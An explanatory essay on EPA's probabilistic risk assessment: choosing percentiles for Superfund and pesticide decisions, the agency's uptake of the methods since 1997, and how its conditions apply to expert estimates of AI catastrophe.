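The most direct solution is to put the links into the model. Where possible, EPA prefers this to imposing a correlation during sampling. For a chain of events, the analyst estimates the probability of each event given that all the earlier ones have happened. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the probability of the whole chain, whether or not the events are independent. If the first event has a probability of 50% and each of the next five has a conditional probability of 80%, the chance of all six is 0.5 × 0.8⁵, or 16%.

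This works only if the people supplying the numbers imagine that the earlier events have happened. If they instead use the overall probability of 50% at each step, the result returns to 1.6%. The conditional probabilities are also hard to measure when the full sequence has never occurred, and small disagreements about them compound. Using 60% for each later step gives about 4%, and using 90% gives about 30%.

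## Which percentile should decide a cleanup?

A simulation produces thousands of risk estimates, but a risk manager has to compare a single number with the limit. In its Superfund guidance, EPA tells managers to choose a percentile between the 90th and the 99.9th to represent the reasonable maximum exposure, the highest exposure reasonably expected at a site. It recommends starting from the 95th.

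If the cancer risk at the chosen percentile is below 1 in 10,000, Superfund generally doesn't require a cleanup, unless the site harms the environment or breaks another legal standard. If the risk is higher, the site may need one.

### How the percentile can reverse a decision

Suppose the risk across the people at a site is lognormal, with a median of 1 in a million and a log-standard deviation of 2.

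| Value the manager uses | Risk (chances in a million) | Above the limit of 100? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 7.4 | no |
| 90th percentile | 13 | no |
| 95th percentile | 27 | no |
| 99th percentile | 105 | yes |
| 99.9th percentile | 480 | yes |

A manager who uses the 95th percentile would find a risk well below the limit and leave this site alone, while one who uses the 99.9th would find a risk nearly five times the limit. Both can see from the same data that about 1.1% of people have a risk above the limit, but they disagree about whether that is acceptable. Using the 95th percentile allows up to 5% of people to be above the limit, and using the 99.9th allows only 0.1%. Soil sampling can't determine which share is right, so this is a policy choice. EPA leaves it to the risk manager and highly recommends consulting the site's risk assessor.

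The choice of percentile can matter even more once a cleanup is justified. If no other legal standard sets the cleanup goal, the starting point is a risk of 1 in a million. A manager who used the 99.9th percentile would therefore start with the goal of cutting contamination at this site by a factor of 480, but could relax that goal later because of cost or feasibility. A manager who used the 95th percentile would not require a cleanup.

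The percentile matters less when people's risks are more alike. At EPA's imaginary wildlife refuge, the risk after the survey was 160 in a million at the 90th percentile and 530 in a million at the 99.9th, so every percentile EPA permits supported a cleanup. But the choice of percentile can still change the decision when a narrow distribution lies close to the limit. EPA's *Choosing a Percentile of Acute Dietary Exposure as a Threshold* (2000), a policy paper from the agency's pesticide office, gives a hypothetical example in which exposure is 98% of the safe dose at the 99th percentile and 108% at the 99.9th.

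### Reasons to move away from the 95th percentile

EPA suggests a lower percentile, such as the 90th, when information from the site shows that the risk estimate is probably too high. It suggests a higher one, such as the 98th or 99th, when the estimate is probably too low or very uncertain. An estimate can be too high or too low because its inputs don't represent the site well. The national default for workers is 250 days a year on site, but railroad workers may be there for only 100, so the default would overestimate their exposure. An analyst who measured metals only in fish fillets would underestimate the exposure of local people who also eat the internal organs, where some metals collect.

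Changing the percentile is a clumsy way to correct such errors. The default for railroad workers overstates their risk by a factor of 2.5. In the invented distribution, moving from the 95th to the 90th percentile roughly halves the estimate, which is close to the right correction. In the earlier well example, where risks vary much less, the same move lowers the estimate by only about 20%. The size of the correction depends on how much risk varies from person to person, not on the size of the error. If the manager knows that the right figure is 100 days, putting that figure into the model is simpler and more accurate.

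Changing the percentile makes more sense as a way to account for things the simulation leaves out, such as uncertainty about toxicity. EPA suggests that managers consider how severe the harm is, whether it is reversible, whether the chemical builds up in the food chain and how protective the toxicity value already is. For methylmercury, a model of how different people's bodies process the chemical gave acceptable daily intakes of one to three times the official reference dose. The official value is therefore at the cautious end of that range, which is a reason not to choose a very high percentile as well.

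Several of these reasons can apply at once. EPA describes a neighbourhood with a heavy metal in the soil, where the risks between the 90th and 99.9th percentiles overlap the range from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000. The soil sampling was well designed, the body absorbs relatively little of this form of the metal, grass covers every yard, and biological tests found normal levels, but the two most influential inputs came from national data. EPA concludes that the assessment probably overstates the risk, and that the manager could use the 95th percentile or lower.

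The biological tests are good evidence for that conclusion. But well-designed sampling is a reason to trust the estimate, not a reason to lower it. If the model already includes the low absorption, lowering the percentile because of it counts it twice. EPA gives no weights for these factors, so another manager could reasonably stay at the 95th percentile, or go higher because of the national data.

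After a two-dimensional analysis, the manager also has to decide how sure to be about the risk at the chosen percentile. In EPA's earlier soil example, the limit is 20 in a million. A manager who relied on the middle estimate (19) would not clean up the site, but one who wanted to be 95% sure would use the upper end of the range (31) and clean it up. EPA tells managers to consider this uncertainty but doesn't set a level of confidence.

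### A dispute over plutonium

EPA describes a former nuclear site with plutonium in the soil. The initial cleanup goal, based on the 95th percentile, was 200 picocuries of radioactivity per gram of soil (pCi/g). The surrounding communities strongly opposed this goal, and the cleanup made little progress for years. Residents pointed out that many exposure assumptions were not specific to the site, and some thought people were exposed more often and for longer than the analysis assumed. With the communities' assumptions, the goal would have been 75 pCi/g.

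The manager could have paid for a study of how people used the area, but instead moved to the 99th percentile, judging that the extra cleanup was affordable and that the communities would accept it. The communities quickly agreed, and work went ahead. EPA doesn't say what cleanup goal the 99th percentile produced. If risk was proportional to concentration and lognormal, with a log-standard deviation of about 1.4, the goal would have matched the communities' 75 pCi/g.

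Changing the percentile was a practical way to end a long dispute, but the residents had challenged the inputs, so nobody found out who was right about the exposure. The manager based the choice of percentile partly on cost and partly on what the communities would accept. Superfund managers may weigh both when they set a final cleanup level, but here both also influenced the estimate of the highest reasonable exposure, which is supposed to describe the people at the site. A less organised community with the same plutonium might therefore have had to accept 200 pCi/g.

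EPA continues the example with two graphs, which use a risk limit of 10 in a million and don't match the earlier figures. The 95th percentile gives a goal of about 75 pCi/g, and moving to the 90th relaxes it to about 125 (or 100, according to a caption). At the 99.9th percentile, none of the goals EPA tried is strict enough, not even 25 pCi/g. But the 95th percentile is itself so uncertain that the goal based on it could be anywhere from 25 to 250 pCi/g. EPA says the manager may find this range too wide to set a goal. Better data would help that manager far more than debating whether to use the 90th or 95th percentile.

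### How many people are above the limit?

The same percentile can leave a handful of people above the risk limit or hundreds of thousands, depending on how many people are exposed. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that one EPA region sampled 13 Superfund sites and found a median of 250 people potentially at risk per site. If the risk at the 95th percentile equalled the limit, about 12 of the 250 would be above it. A site that small probably has no one at the 99.9th percentile, which represents the most exposed person in a thousand.

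The percentile also depends on who is included in the population. Suppose 4% of the residents near a river eat fish they catch there and have a risk of 500 in a million, while everyone else's risk is close to zero. The 95th percentile for all residents is then close to zero, although the people who fish have five times the maximum acceptable risk. EPA says an analyst who identifies such a group can treat it as a separate population. That would reveal the problem here, but only if someone knew to look for people who fish.

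### Why the pesticide office starts at the 99.9th percentile

Almost everyone in the United States, about 270 million people in 2000, eats food that may contain pesticide residues. To judge whether a pesticide's residues are safe, EPA's pesticide office estimates how much people swallow in a single day. It generally compares the 99.9th percentile of those exposures with a safe dose, which is usually at most one-hundredth of the highest dose that caused no observed harm in animals.

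If the 99.9th percentile equals the safe dose, about 270,000 people exceed that dose on any given day, compared with 2.7 million at the 99th percentile and 13.5 million at the 95th. Some critics therefore considered even the 99.9th percentile too lenient. EPA replied that a typical person would exceed the safe dose only once every two or three years, usually by a small amount, and that the safe dose already includes a wide margin.

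Other critics thought the policy too strict, because a few odd survey answers or unusually high residues could determine the result. So when exposure at the 99.9th percentile exceeds the safe dose, the pesticide office checks which data caused this, and it can use another percentile if those data are unrepresentative. After several dozen assessments, the office expected to keep the 99.9th percentile in the vast majority of cases.

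The office had previously used the 95th percentile, so the change looks like a large increase in strictness. For one widely used pesticide, EPA compared the two methods:

| Group | 95th percentile, old method | 99.9th percentile, new method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US population | 770% of the safe dose | 50% |
| Children aged 1 to 6 | 1,610% | 67% |

The old method assumed that farmers had treated every crop for which the pesticide was approved, and that all of this food carried the maximum legal residue. The new one used more realistic data on both. These data lowered the estimates far more than the higher percentile raised them, so a percentile alone is a poor measure of how strict a rule is.

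For long-term exposure, the pesticide office used average residues and average food consumption. The harm depends on exposure over months or years, so a single day of heavy eating matters much less. EPA also considered its food surveys too limited for a Monte Carlo analysis of this kind of exposure.

### Using the mean instead

Cost-benefit analysis generally uses the mean risk, because multiplying it by the number of people gives the expected number of cancers. With the invented distribution, that number is about 0.002 among 250 people and about 2,000 among 270 million. If a cleanup for the 250 people cost $4 million and removed all the risk, it would cost about $2 billion for each cancer avoided, though later residents would benefit too. The percentiles are the same for both populations, so a manager who looks only at percentiles can't see the difference in expected cancers.

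US agencies have had to assess the costs and benefits of their major regulations since 1993, as Robinson notes, but decisions about individual Superfund sites follow their own criteria. Viscusi and Hamilton criticise EPA in *The Benefits and Costs of Regulatory Reforms for Superfund* (1997) for giving a risk to one person the same weight as a risk to a large population.

*Conservative versus Mean Risk Assessments* (Viscusi, Hamilton and Dockins, 1997) examined 141 sites and found that EPA's cautious inputs produced risk estimates 27 times as high as mean inputs did. It also found that using mean inputs would have made cleanup discretionary at more than 40% of the sites that required it. In the invented distribution, 27 times the mean is at about the 99.6th percentile, near the top of the range EPA later recommended.

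The main objection to using the mean is that it can leave a few people at high risk unprotected. A contribution to Issues in Science and Technology's *The Superfund Debate* points out that pollution from a waste site may reach only a few people nearby. A decision based on expected cancers could then leave the pollution in place unless its victims are "lucky enough to be many in number". A percentile limit gives a person near a small site the same protection as someone near a large one.

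The mean isn't always the more lenient choice, however. In the river example, the mean risk is 20 in a million, while the 95th percentile is close to zero. Both are below the limit of 100 in a million, so a manager using either one for all residents together would miss the risk to people who fish.

### Should the percentile be fixed?

Oregon's cleanup rules specify the percentiles. *OAR 340-122-0115 Definitions*, in the Oregon Administrative Rules, limits the cancer risk from each chemical to 1 in a million at the 90th percentile and 10 in a million at the 95th. For several chemicals together, both limits are ten times higher. The invented site would fail either test, although it passes at EPA's starting point. Oregon's percentiles are at the low end of EPA's range, but three of its four limits are at least ten times stricter than 100 in a million. The fourth, for several chemicals together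 at the 95th percentile, is 100 in a million.

With a fixed percentile, companies and residents know the standard in advance, and similar sites get similar treatment. Consistency between countries can matter too. Canada's Pest Management Regulatory Agency adopted the American pesticide policy in 2003 to help harmonise risk assessments under the North American Free Trade Agreement.

A fixed percentile also leaves less to bargain over. Viscusi and Hamilton, in *Are Risk Regulators Rational?*, studied cleanup decisions at 130 hazardous waste sites and found that political factors and biases in how people perceive risk largely explained the target risk levels that regulators chose. They didn't study the choice of percentile, and some political influence is legitimate, since Superfund managers are supposed to consider whether the community accepts a cleanup. But letting managers choose the percentile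 as well as the target gives them a second way to reach the decision they prefer.

Even after a rule sets the percentile, people can still bargain over the inputs. The Oregon rules also define a probabilistic assessment as one that accounts for both variability and uncertainty, in toxicity as well as exposure. Two analysts could therefore calculate very different 95th percentiles for the same site, depending on how much uncertainty they included. *OAR 340-122-0084 Risk Assessment* also allows whoever conducts the assessment to choose, subject to conditions, between a point estimate and a probabilistic method.

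The best argument for letting managers choose the percentile is that data quality varies. A 95th percentile based on cautious guesses may be far above the true one, as the old pesticide estimates probably were, while one based on a survey that missed the most exposed people may be far below it. A manager who always used the 95th would treat both as equally protective. But this is mostly a reason to correct the inputs or report how biased they might be. Discretion over the percentile is most useful for known problems that the analyst can't model.

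EPA allows managers to evaluate the whole range from the 90th to the 99.9th percentile, so they can see which percentiles would require a cleanup before they choose one. A manager could instead name the percentile in the workplan, before running the simulation, and give written reasons for any later change. EPA's pesticide office already promises to explain any departure from its policy.

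## How often has EPA used probabilistic assessment since 1997?

EPA's pesticide office uses probabilistic assessment routinely and had completed several dozen assessments by 2000. How often the rest of the agency uses it is much less clear, because the main reviews of its practice gathered examples and opinions instead of counting assessments.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Human Health Risk Assessment* (2006) that EPA was only "beginning to embrace" probabilistic methods nine years after it issued the policy. The agency still described most uncertainty in words. It had begun to use distributions for exposure but seldom used them for dose-response, and in 2004 its staff had conceded that it could use probabilistic methods more often. GAO reviewed the offices for air, water, pesticides, toxic substances and research. It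 left out the regional offices and Superfund, the programme with the most detailed guidance, because they mostly assess individual sites.

GAO also surveyed 270 of EPA's risk assessors, and 221 replied. At least two-thirds of those who had used EPA's guidelines and reference documents, which include the Guiding Principles, found them moderately or very helpful. For policy documents, including the 1997 policy, the share was between one-third and two-thirds. These figures cover only assessors who had used the documents, so they don't measure how many had.

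EPA cites a 2007 review by Lester and colleagues, who found more than 20 probabilistic assessments that EPA and others had done since 2000. They sorted these into site-specific and regional assessments, so the count probably includes few national ones like the pesticide office's and is best read as a minimum.

### What the sixteen case studies can show

EPA described its experience in *Using Probabilistic Methods to Enhance the Role of Risk Analysis in Decision-Making*, a draft it released in August 2009, and in the final white paper of July 2014. Both contain the same sixteen case studies. The table counts each study under every office that took part, so its rows add up to more than sixteen.

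| Office | Single numbers with sensitivity analysis | One-dimensional Monte Carlo and similar methods | Two-dimensional Monte Carlo, expert elicitation and other advanced methods | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research and Development | 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Pesticides | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Air | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Water | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Region 2 (Superfund) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Region 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
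| Policy | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All, counting each study once | 2 | 5 | 9 | 16 |

The 16 case studies cover only 13 separate projects, because three pairs each describe two parts of the same project. One of the 13 used only single numbers to estimate how much pollution reaches a bay in Maine from the air. Another was a method of choosing which streams and estuaries to sample, which is not a risk assessment. That leaves 11 projects from a period that EPA gives as 10 to 15 years. But EPA has reused some of the models many times, so one project can represent many assessments.

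EPA picked the studies to illustrate a range of methods, so they don't show what is typical. More than half used the most advanced methods, but if EPA followed its own tiered approach, most of its analyses would be simple.

The only Superfund site on the list is the Hudson River, where EPA finished its risk assessment in November 2000, thirteen months before it issued the Superfund guidance. None of the case studies therefore shows the 2001 process in use. EPA also added no examples between 2009 and 2014, even though it was trying to persuade its staff to use these methods. The reason may only be that the paper took a long time to publish.

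EPA also slightly weakened its claim about how widely the methods were used. It wrote in the draft that "most" of its programme offices and regions had used some form of them, but changed this to "many" in the final version. Both claims are broad, because EPA counted qualitative ways of dealing with uncertainty as well as simulations.

### What the simulations changed

At the Hudson River site in New York, the main risk came from eating fish contaminated with PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals. Superfund assessors usually assume that exposure lasts as long as a person lives in the area, but an angler may move and keep fishing in the same place, or stop fishing without moving. Region 2 combined a state survey of anglers with census data on how often people moved, and found that both the typical and high-end durations of fishing were longer than the defaults. It also used the longer durations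 in its ordinary point estimates, so a probabilistic study of one input raised the estimated cancer risk before anyone ran the full simulation.

The full simulation mostly confirmed the point estimates. For a highly exposed angler, the point estimate of cancer risk was 1,000 in a million, ten times the top of Superfund's acceptable range. It fell at about the 95th percentile of the simulated risks. For a typical angler, the point estimate was 30 in a million and the simulated median was 60. For a highly exposed young child, the point estimate of the hazard index was 104 (the level of concern is 1), which fell between the 95th and 99th percentiles.

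Region 2 also tried 72 combinations of assumptions, such as where people fished and how much of the PCBs was lost in cooking. At any given percentile, the results differed by a factor of somewhat less than 100. If the main estimate was near the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale, even the combination with the lowest risk would have put the 95th percentile at about the limit of 1 in 10,000. The simulation therefore strengthened EPA's case for a conclusion it had already reached.

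The second example is playsets and decks made of wood treated with chromated copper arsenate, a preservative that contains arsenic. Children pick up residue on their hands and put their hands in their mouths. After scientific advisers recommended a probabilistic model in 2001, EPA's staff first looked for the inputs that mattered most. They ran the model with every input at its median, then moved one input at a time to its 25th or 75th percentile. Unlike the sensitivity ratio, this method accounts for how much each input varies.

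Six inputs stood out:

- the amount of residue on the wood
- the share of it that transfers to skin
- how much of the hand a child mouths
- how often the child does so
- how often the child washes
- how much of the child's outdoor time away from home is spent on treated playsets

The staff's second method was to fit a regression to the results, but EPA says they reused the data points from the first method. The agreement between the two methods was therefore weak confirmation. Neither method was well suited to finding interactions between inputs.

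The two-dimensional simulation that followed gave results consistent with other organisations' point estimates. EPA then used it to compare remedies. Sealing the wood reduced exposure the most, and more frequent hand washing also helped. EPA recommended both to homeowners, and worked with the Consumer Product Safety Commission on a two-year study of how well different sealants reduced the residue. The simulation showed how the remedies affected children with different habits, though single numbers would have been enough for a rough comparison. The final exposure report did not come out until 2005, about four years after the advisers' recommendation.

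Probabilistic methods made a bigger difference to the assessment of organophosphates, a family of pesticides that affect the nervous system. A 1996 law required EPA to consider the combined effects of pesticides that cause harm in the same way. In 2006 the agency assessed 30 organophosphates together, covering food, drinking water and exposure when pesticides are applied. It started from what people in a national survey had eaten, and used software that tracked when exposures occurred. Adding up 30 high-end estimates would instead have described someone who gets a large dose of every pesticide from every source on the same day.

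Some of the inputs still came from models. Measurements of pesticides in drinking water were too inconsistent to use alone, so the analysts estimated how often several pesticides would occur together and checked their estimates against the measurements. The simulation could account for these overlaps, which is hard to do by adding up single-number estimates.

A simulation can also show that a best estimate is on the low side. When EPA reviewed its ozone standard, it estimated from its best inputs that 20% of children were exposed to more than 0.08 parts per million over eight hours while moderately active. After EPA allowed for uncertainty in the main inputs, the 95% interval was 19% to 24%, so the single estimate was near the bottom. EPA considered the interval narrow enough to rely on. In March 2008 it tightened the standard from 0.08 to 0.075 parts per million, partly because of the exposure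 estimates.

### What EPA promised and what it delivered

In 1997 EPA said it would follow up its policy with training, case studies, technical guidance and research on dose-response. In 2001 it announced a workbook, Part B, to accompany the Superfund guidance.

EPA's record is best on technical guidance. Its pesticide office issued guidance in 1998, and the Superfund guidance followed in 2001. But the agency-wide set of case studies didn't appear in draft until 2009, twelve years after the policy, and in 2014 EPA still wanted more guidance on which statistical tools to use, when to use them and how to use the results in a decision.

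Training was patchier, though some offices held sessions on Monte Carlo software. In 2006, over 70% of the assessors who answered GAO's survey said that more in-depth or relevant training would help them. They were talking about risk assessment in general, so this is only indirect evidence about probabilistic methods. In 2014, EPA recommended introductory and advanced training in probabilistic methods for all its offices.

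EPA has been slowest to adopt probabilistic methods for dose-response. One exception is a 2005 drinking-water rule on *Cryptosporidium*, a parasite that causes diarrhoea. EPA's analysis included uncertainty about how the chance of infection depends on the number of parasites a person swallows, and this mattered more than any other part of the model. EPA added more dose-response models after its Science Advisory Board commented on the analysis. Yet in 2014 EPA described the use of probabilistic models for toxicity data as "very limited", and it was still discussing their adoption in 2024.

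The workbook seems never to have appeared. EPA's current web menu of Superfund guidance includes Volume III Part A but no Part B of that volume. (The Part B on the menu belongs to an older volume.)

### Why EPA hasn't used it more

EPA had several reasons to want wider use of probabilistic assessment. Outside advisers had been asking it since 1983 to deal with uncertainty more fully. Opponents had also challenged EPA under federal laws on administrative procedure and data quality for failing to analyse uncertainty fully, so better analysis offered some legal protection.

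The most obvious obstacle is that simulations take more staff time and, according to EPA, different skills. Offices also differ in how much time and data they have for each assessment, which helps explain why some use the method much more than others. The toxic substances office, for example, reviews about 2,000 new chemicals a year, generally within 90 days each, and according to GAO the law doesn't require every applicant to do laboratory tests. The office has neither the time nor the data for a model like the one for treated wood.

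The pesticide office has strict deadlines too, but manufacturers must give it data. It can also reuse the same food surveys and software from one pesticide to the next, so later assessments take much less work. A Superfund region often has to start again with new soil samples and a different group of residents, which makes a simulation harder to justify unless the site is large or controversial. Region 2 said it ran one for the Hudson because the site was large and complex and public interest was high.

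Unfamiliarity is another reason EPA doesn't use probabilistic assessment more often. EPA cites a 1993 survey in which many of its senior managers could interpret information about uncertainty if it was presented in a way that suited their needs. In a 2006 survey of former EPA officials, most had difficulty with the usual scientific presentations. Experts also told GAO about a cultural resistance to departing from established methods. Rare use also contributes to the unfamiliarity, since managers who seldom see a distribution have little chance to get used to one. The pesticide office shows that staff can adopt the methods when they have a standard tool and a repeated need for it.

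Some managers also doubt that a distribution helps with a yes-or-no decision, such as whether an exposure exceeds a limit. EPA replies that a simulation can show how confident a manager should be in the answer, but admits that describing uncertainty more fully sometimes makes it less clear how to estimate the risk.

Fear of delay is harder to assess. The Center for Progressive Reform warned in 2009 that replacing defaults with data could draw EPA into a "regulatory quagmire". It asked whether the agency should rely on pesticide manufacturers' surveys of residues in shops, or assume the maximum legal residue so that it could avoid the argument and move on to the next decision. The Center didn't accuse companies of using simulations to stall. EPA lists the appearance of delay among the obstacles.

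However, more analysis can save time later. EPA says the White House budget office's review of the *Cryptosporidium* rule was straightforward because the analysis was rigorous and the interested parties had already signed an agreement. The case therefore doesn't show how much the analysis helped on its own.

The last explanation is that EPA's tiered approach is working as intended. If a cautious point estimate is enough for most decisions, simulations should be rare, and a low count would not mean that staff are neglecting the guidance. Testing this explanation would require a count of the assessments that came close to the limit but still stopped at a point estimate. The sixteen case studies can't provide that count because they include only projects that EPA chose to show.

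Tiering and the cost of each new assessment together explain the pattern across offices fairly well. They don't justify the missing workbook or the slow progress on dose-response, since a workbook and faster progress might have made later assessments cheaper.

### Where things stand in 2025 and 2026

The 1997 and 2001 documents are still on EPA's website. The page for the Guiding Principles, last updated in August 2024, calls them "a minimum set of principles" that should not prevent analysts from using better methods. The documents' presence on the website is weak evidence that staff still apply them. Their effect depends on whether EPA has people with the time and skills to use them and to check other people's work.

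In July 2025 EPA announced that it would close its Office of Research and Development. The office had taken part in seven of the sixteen case studies, including the one on treated wood. In GAO's 2006 survey, 46% of assessors said they relied on the office's laboratories to help meet their need for scientific data, and one assessor said the office had helped develop a model for probabilistic assessments.

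The effect will probably differ between offices. The pesticide office can keep running its existing software, and Region 2 did the Hudson assessment itself. Developing a new model for an unfamiliar exposure will be harder without a central research office. Probabilistic toxicity values may be affected most, because each office that writes regulations is now responsible for its own and would have to build the expertise separately.

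## Can the requirements be met for AI catastrophe?

An analyst estimating the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened could meet most of EPA's eight conditions. Some take only effort, while others require a substitute for missing data. EPA wrote in 1997 that the spirit of the conditions applies equally to methods other than Monte Carlo analysis, so it is fair to hold expert surveys and forecasts to them too. The policy's requirement of adequate data and credible assumptions is harder to meet.

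| Condition | Can an assessment of AI catastrophe meet it? | How |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Problem formulation | Yes, with effort | Define the harm, its minimum size and a date |
| 2. Reproducible methods | Partly | Publish the code, the questions and the answers; representativeness has no clear meaning |
| 3. Sensitivity results | Yes, with effort | Vary each judgment and try other models |
| 4. Dependence | With a substitute | Try a range of assumed links |
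| 5. Distributions | With a substitute | Use formal elicitation instead of fitted curves |
| 6. Numerical stability | Yes, easily | Make more draws |
| 7. Point estimate | Yes, with effort | Multiply single best estimates |
| 8. Toxicity alignment | Not literally | Check that the model counts nothing twice |

Condition 1 requires more care for AI catastrophe than for a contaminated well, because people use "AI catastrophe" to mean anything from an expensive cyberattack to human extinction. The analyst also has to say how responsible AI must be for an event to count. If terrorists used a chatbot to plan one step of an attack, it isn't obvious that the attack should count.

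Representativeness, part of Condition 2, makes sense for a survey of water intake, but for AI catastrophe there is no population of comparable worlds to survey. A panel can represent AI experts in general, but that only makes it a better guide to what experts think.

Reproducibility can also conflict with safety. A detailed model of an AI-assisted attack lists the steps and how likely each is to work, which might help an attacker. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts, who favoured sharing broad findings widely and keeping detailed scenarios and numbers for trusted technical bodies. Everyone else would then have to rely on those bodies to reproduce the result.

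The usual practice on Condition 4 is poor. According to Jackson and colleagues, most people who build AI risk models assume that the inputs are independent, rarely with good reason. AI capabilities tend to rise together, so a system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, suggest copulas or Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how events affect each other, with conditional probabilities for each event. Either would satisfy the condition, but both require further judgments, whose uncertainty could outweigh the benefit.

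Condition 8 can't apply literally without a toxicity value, but the mistake it guards against can still happen. Suppose an expert assumes skilled attackers when estimating how often a safeguard will fail. If a later stage of the model then raises the risk to allow for skilled attackers, the model counts their skill twice.

### A distribution over a probability

In the well example, risk varied because residents drank different amounts of water. A defined AI catastrophe either happens by a given date or doesn't, and there is only one world in which it could happen. Its probability therefore can't vary across a population, and the whole spread of the result is uncertainty. EPA's two-loop method would need only its outer loop, because there is no variability for the inner loop to simulate.

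As a result, the 95th percentile means the analyst is 95% sure that a better-informed assessor would give a lower probability, rather than describing a heavily exposed person whom a manager might want to protect. Repeated harms such as AI-assisted fraud are different because losses vary between victims and years.

For a one-off event, the overall chance is the mean of the distribution. Suppose one analyst is certain that the probability is 10%, and another thinks 1% and 19% are equally likely. Both should accept the same bets on the event, but only the second has a good reason to pay for a study that could distinguish 1% from 19%.

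### Why simulation doesn't change the average

Many estimates of AI catastrophe multiply the probabilities of several stages, each conditional on the earlier ones. Call these probabilities p₁ to pₙ. If the analyst's uncertainty about each one is independent of the others, then:

**Mean of (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ) = mean of p₁ × mean of p₂ × … × mean of pₙ**

To see why, take two stages. The mean of their product adds up every pair of values *x* and *y*, weighted by the chance of that pair. Under independence, that chance is P(x) × P(y), so the sum splits into two:

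**Σ Σ x y P(x) P(y) = [Σ x P(x)] × [Σ y P(y)]**

Each further stage repeats the same step. For example, suppose there are three stages, and the analyst thinks each probability is equally likely to be 20% or 80%:

| Stages with a probability of 80% | Chance of this combination | Probability of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1/8 | 0.8% |
| One | 3/8 | 3.2% |
| Two | 3/8 | 12.8% |
| Three | 1/8 | 51.2% |

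The mean is 12.5%, which can be calculated without a simulation as 50% × 50% × 50%. Running 10,000 draws would only reproduce it with some added noise. The simulation does show the spread, with an even chance that the probability is 3.2% or less and a one-in-eight chance that it is above 50%. It can also show which judgments account for most of that spread.

A simulation can change the headline figure when errors in the three judgments are linked. If one mistaken view of AI affects all three, the probabilities might all be 20% or all be 80%. Their product is then either 0.8% or 51.2%, and if the two cases are equally likely, the mean is 26%, more than double the earlier figure. Conditional probabilities account for links between the events, but the analyst's errors in estimating those probabilities can still be linked.

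The same problem arises when an analyst combines experts. If one expert answers 20% for each of three stages and another answers 80%, averaging their answers at each stage and then multiplying gives 12.5%. Multiplying each expert's answers first and then averaging the two results gives 26%. Experts probably do differ in this way. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that people who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for biological risks and nuclear war.

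A simulation's mean will also differ from a point estimate that uses medians. Suppose each of three stages has a median of 1% and a lognormal distribution with a log-standard deviation of 1. Multiplying the medians gives 1 in a million, but the mean of the product is about 4.5 in a million. An analyst who reports a point estimate under Condition 7 should therefore say which kind of "best estimate" it uses.

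### What 272 experts said

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study run from September to November 2025. The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries through invitations, referrals and a public self-nomination form. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. They chose which of 24 kinds of AI risk they knew about and rated their severity, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

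For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it could cause in the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They gave one set of answers assuming business as usual and another assuming that governments and companies take practical, cost-effective precautions. They could revise their answers in later rounds, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three rounds.

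The average probability of catastrophe under business as usual was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With precautions it was above 10% for five of them, and at least 5% for all 24. Four of the highest-ranked risks were:

| Risk | Business as usual | 95% interval | With precautions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
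| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |

These figures depend heavily on the endpoint. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the global collapse of democracy. These harms are very unequal. US agencies have commonly valued a life at around $10 million, so a million deaths would be equivalent to $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. An expert who expected a very costly cyberattack could give the same answer as one who expected a deadly pandemic.

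The scale also left out losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. After a pilot, the researchers raised the financial threshold for a catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some AI risks already cost more than $10 billion a year, but the next level down still ended at $10 billion. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say that small changes to the definitions could move some risks across the 10% line.

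The intervals show how much the panel's average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how uncertain the risk is. With enough experts, the intervals would be very narrow even if every expert were guessing.

Readers also cannot add the risks up, because the categories overlap. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon, for example, could belong to two of them. If 18 catastrophes were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be 85%. Without independence, the averages, taken at face value, imply only that the chance of at least one is 21.5% or more. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the combined probability, and they warn readers not to infer it.

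By EPA's standards, the study does well on disclosure. The data are public, the endpoint has a date, and the paper describes the figures as beliefs, not calibrated frequencies. The study's choice of experts is weaker. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk, and then rate the risks they work on, may well be more worried than their colleagues. The study also used an online survey on many risks, whereas EPA's fine-particle study allowed about eight hours of questioning on essentially one quantity.

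### A tournament between experts and forecasters

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, collected forecasts from 169 participants. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI or nuclear war, and the rest were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

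The participants debated for months and could earn money for persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side changed the other's views much. The people most worried about AI made extreme long-run forecasts but not extreme short-run ones, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. Karger and colleagues think this fits people who look for evidence that confirms their views when they won't soon be proved wrong. It also fits a belief that AI will become dangerous only when it is far more capable, because someone who believed that would make ordinary short-run forecasts.

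Who took part also matters. About 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, told the Forecasting Research Institute that they had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common.

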